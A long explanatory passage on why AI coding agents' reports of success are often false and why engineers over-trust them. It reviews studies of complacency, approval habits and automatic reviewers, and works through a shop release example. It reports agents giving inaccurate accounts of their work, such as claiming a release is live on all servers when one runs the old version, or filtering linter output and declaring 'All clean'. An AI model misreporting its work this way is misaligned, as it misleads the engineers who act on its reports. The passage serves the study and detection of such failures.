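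Developers also reuse the same tests while improving a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still has sections on coding deception and a broken search tool, two problems OpenAI worked on for GPT-5. Repeating a test makes models easier to compare, but the developer may gradually fit its training to that test. Greenblatt suspects that this helps explain why Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 behaved worse than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect. He also suggests commercial pressure and his own unusual use of the models as reasons.

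A fixed test gets easier as models improve, but users give better models harder jobs. Suppose a model and its successor both misreport 5% of the tasks that are easy for them and 50% of those that are hard. If every task in the old test is easy for the successor, the misreporting rate on that test will fall to about 5%. But if users move on to work that is hard for the successor, half of its reports could still be false.

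## Why people believe fluent reports

A false report is most harmful when someone acts on it. If a model reports "Version 4.2.0 is live on all three servers" while web-3 is still running the old checkout program, an engineer who queries each server loses only a minute. If the engineer closes the ticket without checking, web-3 keeps running the old program until somebody notices.

### When reliance becomes over-trust

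An engineer could sensibly accept every report from an agent without checking if the reports were right 999 times in 1,000 and the mistakes were easy to undo. Over-trust means relying on reports more than their accuracy warrants, so an observer who sees an engineer checking very little can't call it over-trust without knowing how often the reports are wrong.

A user's trust, like an agent's own estimates, can be too high on average, or it can be about as high for false reports as for true ones, so that the user checks a few reports but not the ones that most need checking.

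People can over-trust a report in at least three ways. They may take fluency, such as clear prose, precise detail and a confident tone, as a sign of accuracy. They may show *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a machine less closely than its error rate calls for. They may also show *automation bias*, which means following a machine even though other evidence contradicts it.

In the shop example, an engineer might believe the report because it reads like good work. After seeing 30 clean releases, the engineer might become complacent and stop checking the servers. If a customer then complains that the gift-note box is missing, automation bias might lead the engineer to assume the customer is mistaken because the agent confirmed the release.

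Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and attributed both complacency and bias to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training does not remove them. Their review predates today's language models, so evidence on fluency has to come from newer experiments.

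### What readers take from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge an answer from its wording. They had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answer trivia questions. For each answer they calculated the model's internal confidence, a probability that users do not normally see. Participants read the question, the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Most had no specialist knowledge, and for the trivia questions they were told not to look anything up.

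Participants greatly overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

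The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability, and very little of it reached the reader.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave readers answers that included "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", along with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers sensibly trusted "I am not sure" least, but they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. The extra text did not help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

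The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Honest wording can therefore reduce over-trust if the model's own estimate is good. Coding agents' stated estimates of success are often poor, so wording that reflected them would not help much.

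Although the participants became better at judging how confident to be, their own answers were no more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the right one. But an engineer who reads "I haven't confirmed web-3" in a report can query web-3 to find out.

The experiment also shows that heavy reliance is not the same as over-trust. Participants gave the model's answer to the exam questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They would have scored higher by always following the model, even though they overrated it.

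The models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. People probably overestimate the accuracy of current models by less on ordinary questions. The effect of length is more worrying for engineering reports, because agents write long ones.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the fault

Most of those participants could not check the answers, but programmers can run the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an obvious fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in the other two it contained a silent defect that those checks did not catch. The instructions included a warning that passing the checks did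 not guarantee correct code.

In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up a customer's charges, but a silent defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the defect. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should be zero.

Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The researchers traced what happened in each case.

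| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Complacency could explain the six tasks in which participants did no checking of their own. Automation bias seems to fit the five in which they had the evidence in front of them, although they may have misread the output. Neither explanation fits the largest group well, because those participants did check, but in a way that was unlikely to expose the fault. The shop's agent did the same when it requested a health page, a check that any version would have passed. Some participants asked the agent they were working with to check the code.

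In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants also rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would learn very little by asking whether they were sure.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on how many defects people fixed.

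Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the real risks, and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the gain. If feedback explains the rest, engineers have less chance to improve in ordinary work, because an engineer who accepts a false report usually gets no feedback until something breaks.

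An obvious failure may also make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that one success may be enough to restore trust. The evidence is weak because the 11 tasks came from six people. Participants also fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure, so a return to normal attention would not by itself explain a drop to 9%.

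The overall failure rate also depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if the work mattered. The experiment shows that people can test an agent's work, miss a fault and still feel sure they missed nothing, but it does not show that programmers in general miss 61% of agents' mistakes.

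### Approving one action after another

Many harnesses ask the user for permission before the agent runs a command. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't establish that users trust the agent too much. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are capable of refusing.

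A better test is to plant a bad request and see who notices. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

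The decline is consistent with complacency. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a production database. The sessions that reached 50 requests may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic was announcing a replacement for manual approval and had an interest in showing that people do it badly. Still, the refusal rate was below 14%, so human approval would remain a weak safeguard even if engineers did three times better on their own systems.

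Habits also change over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with more than 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic describes the increase in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some users may just be changing a default setting they dislike.

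The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still watching. But part of the rise may come from switching approvals off, since a user who no longer approves each command can't refuse a bad one and can stop it only by interrupting. Neither number shows whether experienced users catch a larger share of the agent's mistakes.

Code review shows a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also commented on specific lines about a fifth less often as they gained experience. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

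Agents' code may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this but think habituation is the more likely explanation, partly because a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. That evidence is not decisive, because reviewers gain experience as time passes and the two effects are hard to separate. The drop in comments fits both explanations, since better code also needs fewer comments.

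The shift is also modest, with 52% of the reviewers becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of the same question, suggests that the change may be too small to show up in simple statistics about the words reviewers use. Telling habituation from justified trust would require knowing how many of the approved changes were faulty.

### Developers who felt faster

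People can also misjudge how much an agent helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR researchers ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

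The developers predicted beforehand that AI would make them 24% faster, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster*. Afterwards, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that AI had increased their time by 19%.

The trial is evidence that a feeling of smooth progress is a poor guide to results, which may also matter when an agent reports that everything is going well. The developers were sceptical of the tools' output, accepting less than 44% of the generated code and spending 9% of their time cleaning up AI code, but they were still wrong about the benefit. People sometimes cite this result as proof that developers believe whatever AI tells them, but the trial didn't measure that.

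The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. The real gain was probably larger, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, because some developers refused to take part or did not submit tasks they expected AI to speed up.

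Self-reports are still hard to interpret. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew that people's impressions of AI's effect had previously differed from measurements.

### Whether distrust leads to checking

Plenty of evidence shows that developers do not simply accept what agents give them. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, found that professionals carefully review the AI's code rather than simply trusting it, as "vibe coders" do.

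Users also object often in real sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the public collection of coding sessions that Yang and colleagues used, which has grown to almost 18,000 sessions. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50% counting interruptions. The agent stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns.

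These percentages overstate distrust. "Pushback" includes users changing the requirements halfway through, which has no bearing on whether the agent's last report was true. A small language model applied the labels, and it agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases. But even half of the 46% figure, or 23%, would be a lot of disagreement.

Users can object only to problems they notice. In one example, an agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still failing. Security vulnerabilities rarely show up in a screenshot. Users pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code as in sessions where they shared the writing, but Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. The projects may have differed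 in other ways, but frequent pushback did not keep the vulnerabilities out.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether concern leads to checking. It surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Most were very concerned about unsafe commands and excessive permissions, and 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

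Even so, 64% of the developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The types included deployment and database changes, destructive commands and access to secret files. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

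Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely than other developers to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might have both heard about more incidents and approved more requests. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action.

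The survey does not show that awareness makes people careless. It relied on developers' descriptions of their own habits, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. Some respondents may have been watching the agent's output instead of reading each request, since 57% said they monitored it and stepped in when needed. But the survey does not support the idea that engineers who distrust agents will automatically check them.

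Developers who read diffs were less likely to approve deployment changes and destructive commands without checking them. They may just be more careful people, or a diff may give them something specific to look for, which general distrust does not.

### Why checking is costly in operations work

Keeping a live system running involves many small jobs, most of which go well. Suppose an engineer receives 40 agent reports a day, 1 in 200 of them is false, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking every report would take 80 minutes a day, or 400 minutes over a five-day week, and would catch one false report a week on average. That is worth doing only if an undetected false report creates more than 400 minutes of work on average.

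If the agent improves so that only 1 report in 2,000 is false, the engineer spends nearly 67 hours checking for each false report found. Skipping most checks then becomes reasonable, but the rare false report may still be about the production database. The engineer will also have had less practice at spotting false reports. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who made this point about industrial automation in 1983.

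Time pressure makes reports harder to check just when checking matters most. During an outage, an engineer may be reading alerts and answering colleagues while supervising an agent. Parasuraman and Manzey associate this kind of divided attention with complacency. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing.

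The evidence is also tedious to read. An agent's transcript can run to thousands of lines, and server logs are even longer. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Searching the logs is quicker than reading them, but a search can miss errors with unexpected names, as happened after Anthropic's classifier change.

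An agent's report takes seconds to read and looks like one from a competent colleague. It names the version, lists the steps and mentions the tests. When a person writes such a report, the details are reasonably good evidence that the work was done, because they usually come from doing it and would take some effort to invent. A language model can produce the same details almost as easily without having done the work, and training on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. Engineers who trust an agent's detailed report probably do so because trusting detailed reports from people has worked well for them.

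## Checking a report against the system

A reader can check each important claim in a report against evidence that the report's author did not write, rather than judge how convincing the report is. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for writing automatic checks, gives the example of an agent that says it has cancelled a booking when it has not. Only the database shows whether the booking was cancelled.

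Command output quoted in a report is not independent evidence, because the agent typed the quotation. The transcript is better evidence, because the harness records the output. But the agent chose the command, and may have chosen one that hides the problem. In a session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for faults in code, and filtered its output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean". That line shows only that the linter ran, and a later check found a formatting error. The best evidence comes from checking the system again with a command that someone other than the agent chose.

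### Checking the three-server release

In the shop example, the agent reported that version 4.2.0 was live and healthy on all three servers, while web-3 was still running 4.1.7. An engineer could check the report in five steps:

1. Read the running version on each server. The engineer queries web-1, web-2 and web-3 directly, bypassing the load balancer, and gets the version from the running program. The files on disk are not enough, because a server can hold the new files while still running the old program. The reading from web-3 is 4.1.7, so the report is false.
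2. Compare each reading with the intended version. The engineer takes this from the release request, not from the agent's report, and compares build identifiers as well as version numbers. If the agent had built the package from the wrong revision of the code, all three servers could display "4.2.0" and still run the wrong program.
3. Send a test transaction to each server. The engineer places an order with a gift note, reads it back from the orders table and cancels it.
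4. Inspect error rates over a set period, such as 30 minutes, and compare them with the rates before the release. The count should include every kind of error, not just the ones the engineer expects.
5. Record what nobody checked, such as refunds on orders with gift notes.

| Check | False report it would expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version on each server | "Live on all three" while web-3 runs 4.1.7 | The wrong code under the right version number |
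| Build identifier | "4.2.0 is live" when the agent built the wrong revision | A fault in the right revision |
| Test order | "Migration complete" when the new column is missing | Faults that affect only other kinds of order |
| Error rates | "Healthy" while many requests fail | web-3, whose old program runs without errors |
| List of unchecked items | An implied claim that the review covered everything | Risks that the engineer did not think of |

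A clean error log is weak evidence when few requests have arrived. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of requests, the chance that *n* requests all succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. After 300 requests without an error, a fault affecting 1 request in 100 is unlikely, because it would go unnoticed only 5% of the time, but a fault affecting 1 in 1,000 would go unnoticed 74% of the time.

A harness can run such checks before it accepts that a job is finished. *StructAgent* (2026) treats an agent's claim to be done as only a proposal. On one task, the agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences and claimed to be done after 8. A separate auditor reread the spreadsheet, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 cities were filled in. The shop could similarly keep a release ticket open until a program had read the right build identifier from all three servers.

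### Reading back after a change

The version readings and the test order are both read-after-write checks. *Soteria* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents, requires an agent to reread a file after every write. Without enforcement, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash completed one task with two tool calls, one to list some experiments and one to write a results file, and never read the file back. The agent broke at least one of the system's rules in 21 of 43 tasks.

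*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) explains why a tool's reply can differ from its effect. A request may time out after the server has already carried it out. A tool may report success after making only part of a change, or another program may have altered the data in the meantime. The new value may also take time to appear, so an immediate check returns the old one.

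The check also has to cover everything the action was supposed to change. For an invoice, Mansoor and colleagues require that

[the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number matches] ∧ [its amount matches],

where ∧ means "and". A check that only looked for the row would pass an invoice with no amount.

Their check returns "true", "false" or "unknown". After an "unknown", the software waits and reads again, and it repeats the action only after a "false". Likewise, if the request that places the shop's test order times out, the engineer should look for the order in the database before sending another, or the shop may end up with two.

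Mansoor and colleagues tested this in 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest simulated fault rate, an agent that retried without checking duplicated an action in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for one that checked first. In a separate comparison, agents completed about 58% of tasks when they retried without checking, 72% when they checked before each retry, and 80% when they checked but never retried. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking. The researchers wrote the checks by hand for two simple tasks, and real systems would need many more.

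### When agents check their own work

An engineer could ask the agent to run these checks itself. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for ten agents on command-line tasks. The researchers replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution, graded that solution with the official tests and compared the grade with the result of the agent's own check.

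The agents checked their work more than 99% of the time but detected only 61% of the wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 93% of cases, but when it found no error, the solution was right in only 52%. For Claude Opus 4.8, 49% of first solutions were correct, compared with 67% of those that passed the agent's own check.

An engineer can therefore usually believe an agent that reports a failed check, but a report of a passed check is much weaker evidence. One likely reason is that an agent that misunderstands the task writes a check based on the same misunderstanding. Self-checks are still useful because they also lead to repairs. Claude Opus 4.8's final success rate was 78%.

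### False success in 11,755 runs

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the system in two collections of runs. The first has 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the benchmark tau2-bench, covering eight model families such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program compared each run's final database with the correct one to decide whether the run had succeeded. Advani then sorted the failures by phrases in the agent's last message, such as "has been processed" for a claim of success and "I cannot" for an honest failure. A person who read 200 of these runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

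The second collection has 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. The agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so no one had to interpret their wording.

| Setting | Runs | Failures | False success as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |
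| AppWorld | 1,879 | 1,879 | 75.8% |

Across the three customer-service settings, 616 runs ended in false success, which is 36% of failures but only 6% of all runs. False successes made up between 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that often generated arguments in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The AppWorld figure comes from much older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, and excludes runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. The same agents recorded "success" 2,014 times in all, and about 71% of those records were false. Current models probably do much better, but the study did not include them.

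In telecom, the simulated customer could also check and change the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, but Advani also treats this as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only such setting, with just 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ, such as fixing a phone instead of processing a refund. Unclear labels probably do not explain telecom's lower share of false successes, which would still be only about 21% if every ambiguous failure there were counted as one. A better test would give agents the same refund tasks with and without a customer who can see the account.

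### LLM judges and text classifiers

Companies often use an LLM judge to read transcripts and decide whether an agent succeeded. Advani tried five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with several sets of instructions. In customer service, none separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65 (0.5 is chance). Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

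Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as evidence of success. The judges rated runs that ended with words like "successfully" as much more likely to be complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. This is not very strong evidence for that explanation, because an agent's admission of failure is a good reason to think the run failed.

Advani tested the explanation more directly in a smaller experiment, in which GPT-4o rewrote the last message of honest failures as a confident claim of success, leaving the agent's actions unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Confident wording can therefore mislead a judge, but it is not the only cause of error, since removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64.

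Simple text classifiers did better than the judges. They count words and word pairs, and learn from labelled runs which ones accompany false success. On customer-service tasks outside the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the flags were false alarms. A classifier took about a millisecond per run, while a judge took about four seconds.

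The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, which trained on labelled examples that the judges did not have. Every false success also contained a completion phrase, because Advani used these phrases to identify them, but the real successes did not have to contain one. Advani found that hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases made almost no difference, which suggests that the classifiers were not relying on these phrases alone. Even so, a fairer test would limit the real successes to those that end with a similar claim.

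The classifiers' score of 0.95 on AppWorld is little evidence that a classifier can tell false successes from real ones, because every run in that comparison had failed. The score measures how well the classifiers separate false successes from failures that the agent reported. The best judge scored 0.54 on the same task, which makes the gap even larger here. But a company would not need a classifier for this task, because the agent's own "success" or "fail" record already separates the two groups.

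A classifier may also work poorly on a new kind of task. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.69 on average, because much of what they had learned was vocabulary specific to the training setting. The simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new setting. If the shop found one false report a week, it would need about a year to collect 50.

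### What an independent reviewer needs

An AI reviewer can do better than these judges if it can inspect the system. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared several reviewers, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 simulated personal-assistant jobs, which people had graded against 2,586 separate requirements. The researchers scored the reviewers by F1, which combines the share of unmet requirements a reviewer catches with the share of its objections that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

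| Reviewer | Evidence available | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | The agent's response | 0.65 |
| Gandalf | The response and the final system state | 0.92 |
| Sauron, the researchers' own | The response, the system state and the transcript | 0.96 |

The reviewers also differ in design, so access to evidence may not explain the whole gap. But in a separate test, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 when it could not read the transcript.

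Sauron searches the transcript and the system for evidence, and a separate step checks each finding against its source before the finding can count towards a verdict. In one case, an agent asked to update a spending report replied, "Done—report updated." The saved report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved gave $1,832.48. A reader could not have found the mismatch from the reply or the saved report alone.

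Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in runs and paired each faulty run with a clean one. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. Some faults were silent write failures, in which an agent's action appears to work but leaves the system unchanged, much like the release to web-3. Sauron detected all of these without a false alarm. Gandalf flagged clean runs slightly more often than faulty ones, even after the researchers gave it the full transcript. Access to both the transcript and the system is therefore not enough unless the reviewer compares them.

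Sauron cost about $3 per job, which is cheap for a production release but expensive for a one-line fix. All the jobs were simulated office and household tasks done by one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, so Sauron's accuracy on deployments is unknown.

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on its instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and transcripts with two sets of instructions. When asked in one line to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of its objections were correct. When given a detailed procedure for checking quantities, targets, completeness and explanations, it caught 87%, and 91% of its objections were correct. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The page actually had a "Load more" button, and GPT-6 Astra caught the discrepancy only with the detailed procedure.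 The same team developed the procedure and labelled the claims, so the procedure and the labels may share mistakes.

More detailed instructions can also make a reviewer worse. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked older models such as GPT-4o to judge whether short programs met their requirements without running the code. The models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Asking for a fix may encourage a reviewer to find a fault, as bug-hunting prompts also seem to do for some models. Yang and colleagues' procedure instead directs the reviewer to particular records.

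*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer did clearly better when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it read only the changed lines. With the wider access, it caught more faults and made fewer mistaken objections. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer were positive, but a developer can welcome a comment without knowing what the reviewer missed.

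OpenAI's reviewer and its code-writing agent are part of the same model. A fresh session keeps the agent's mistaken assumptions out of the reviewer's context, but the two may still overlook the same things. AI reviewers can also be gullible, as Greenblatt has pointed out. The shop could reduce both risks by giving its reviewer the release request and read-only access to the servers before giving it the agent's report as a list of claims to test.

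### Linking each claim to its evidence

A reviewer can work faster if each statement in the report links to the action behind it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that builds such links while an agent works. The tool saves the messages, commands and results unchanged. A language model then groups them into steps and labels the connections between them, such as a command producing a file, a test checking a change or a result supporting a claim. A reviewer can start from a statement in the final report and follow the links back to the original output.

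For the shop's release, the links might look like this:

| Statement in the report | Linked output | What the output establishes |
|---|---|---|
| "The database migration is complete" | "1 migration applied" | The migration tool reported a change |
| "Version 4.2.0 is live on all three servers" | "4.2.0 sent to 3 servers", exit code 0 | The release command sent the package |
| "Healthy" | One "status: ok" | One unidentified server was healthy |

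Every statement has a link, but the second is false. Tracing is most useful against overclaims, because a statement such as "I checked the version on each server" would have no output to link to. It can also reveal a state error, but only if the reviewer notices that sending a package is not the same as running it.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests, but the agent then noticed that the function did not handle missing points on the route, so it added a safeguard and another test. In its final report, the agent mentioned only a single passing test run, but readers could use the links to see which test covered which behaviour. In the other session, the tool linked a report on air pollution to its tables, its plot and a script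 that had failed before the agent repaired it.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool but did not test whether reviewers find more false claims with it, or how often its links are wrong. They acknowledge that some links may be missing or mistaken because a language model creates them, so they keep the original records available.

Results from another field suggest that mistaken objections could be common. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) had an AI agent compare written claims, including ones about science and climate, with supplied evidence. The agent sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims (89%) that the evidence contradicted or did not clearly support, but also 295 of the 900 claims (33%) that the evidence did support. Command output may be easier to interpret than scientific evidence, but a reviewer that objected to a third of accurate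 statements would soon annoy its users.

### When a check misleads

A check on the wrong target can confirm a false report. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection uploaded a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR" (pull request). The project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. The fix was on the agent's branch but not in the merged code, so checking the branch would have seemed to confirm the report. In the Gemini CLI incident, too, the agent may have looked for the missing files in the wrong place.

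The shop's engineer could make this mistake by copying a server address from the agent's report. If the address leads to staging, the reading of "4.2.0" is accurate but doesn't show what production is running. The engineer should take the addresses from the company's own list of servers, and each reading should include the server's name and environment.

Tests can also pass without covering the change. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. One of Django's "flush" commands, which should immediately send any output the program is holding back, did nothing. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point.

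A small coding model, Qwen3-Coder, made every write trigger a flush but left the flush command broken. The test passed because the writes triggered the flushes it checked for. The patch also caused a new error for outputs that support writing but not flushing.

This test failed on the old code and passed on the new code, so the common safeguard of checking for both results would not have exposed the fault. Gao exposed it by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before calling the command. For the shop, the equivalent is to read back the particular test order with its gift note, not just to confirm that the orders table contains gift notes.

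A test may also never run the code it is supposed to check. In another of Gao's cases, an agent's change broke a function that the test program needed to start. Neither of the two requested sets of tests ran, but the agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. Gao rightly records the result as unknown. A release script that checks only for failed tests would find none and let the change through.

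Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when false reports are rare. Suppose the shop receives 200 reports a week, one of them false, and uses an AI reviewer that detects 97% of false reports and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. The engineer will get about five alerts a week, of which about one is real. If the agent improves until only 1 report in 2,000 is false, there will be about 41 false alarms for each false report the reviewer catches, and the engineer may start dismissing alerts unread. A direct comparison of build identifiers should produce very few false alarms, so the shop can run it on every release and use the AI reviewer only for releases that handle payments or change the database.

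### Checks and damage limits

Backups, narrow permissions and rollback limit the damage from a false report without revealing that it is false. The shop could return web-1 and web-2 to version 4.1.7 within minutes, but nobody would do that while the report described the release as healthy.

Someone also has to check reports that a rollback, backup or staged release worked. After a rollback, an engineer should read the version on each server again, because a rollback can fail on one server just as a release can. The only sure way to confirm that a backup worked is to restore a copy and look at the data. Sending a new version to a small part of production first can limit damage and expose a fault, but only if someone has confirmed which version those servers are running.
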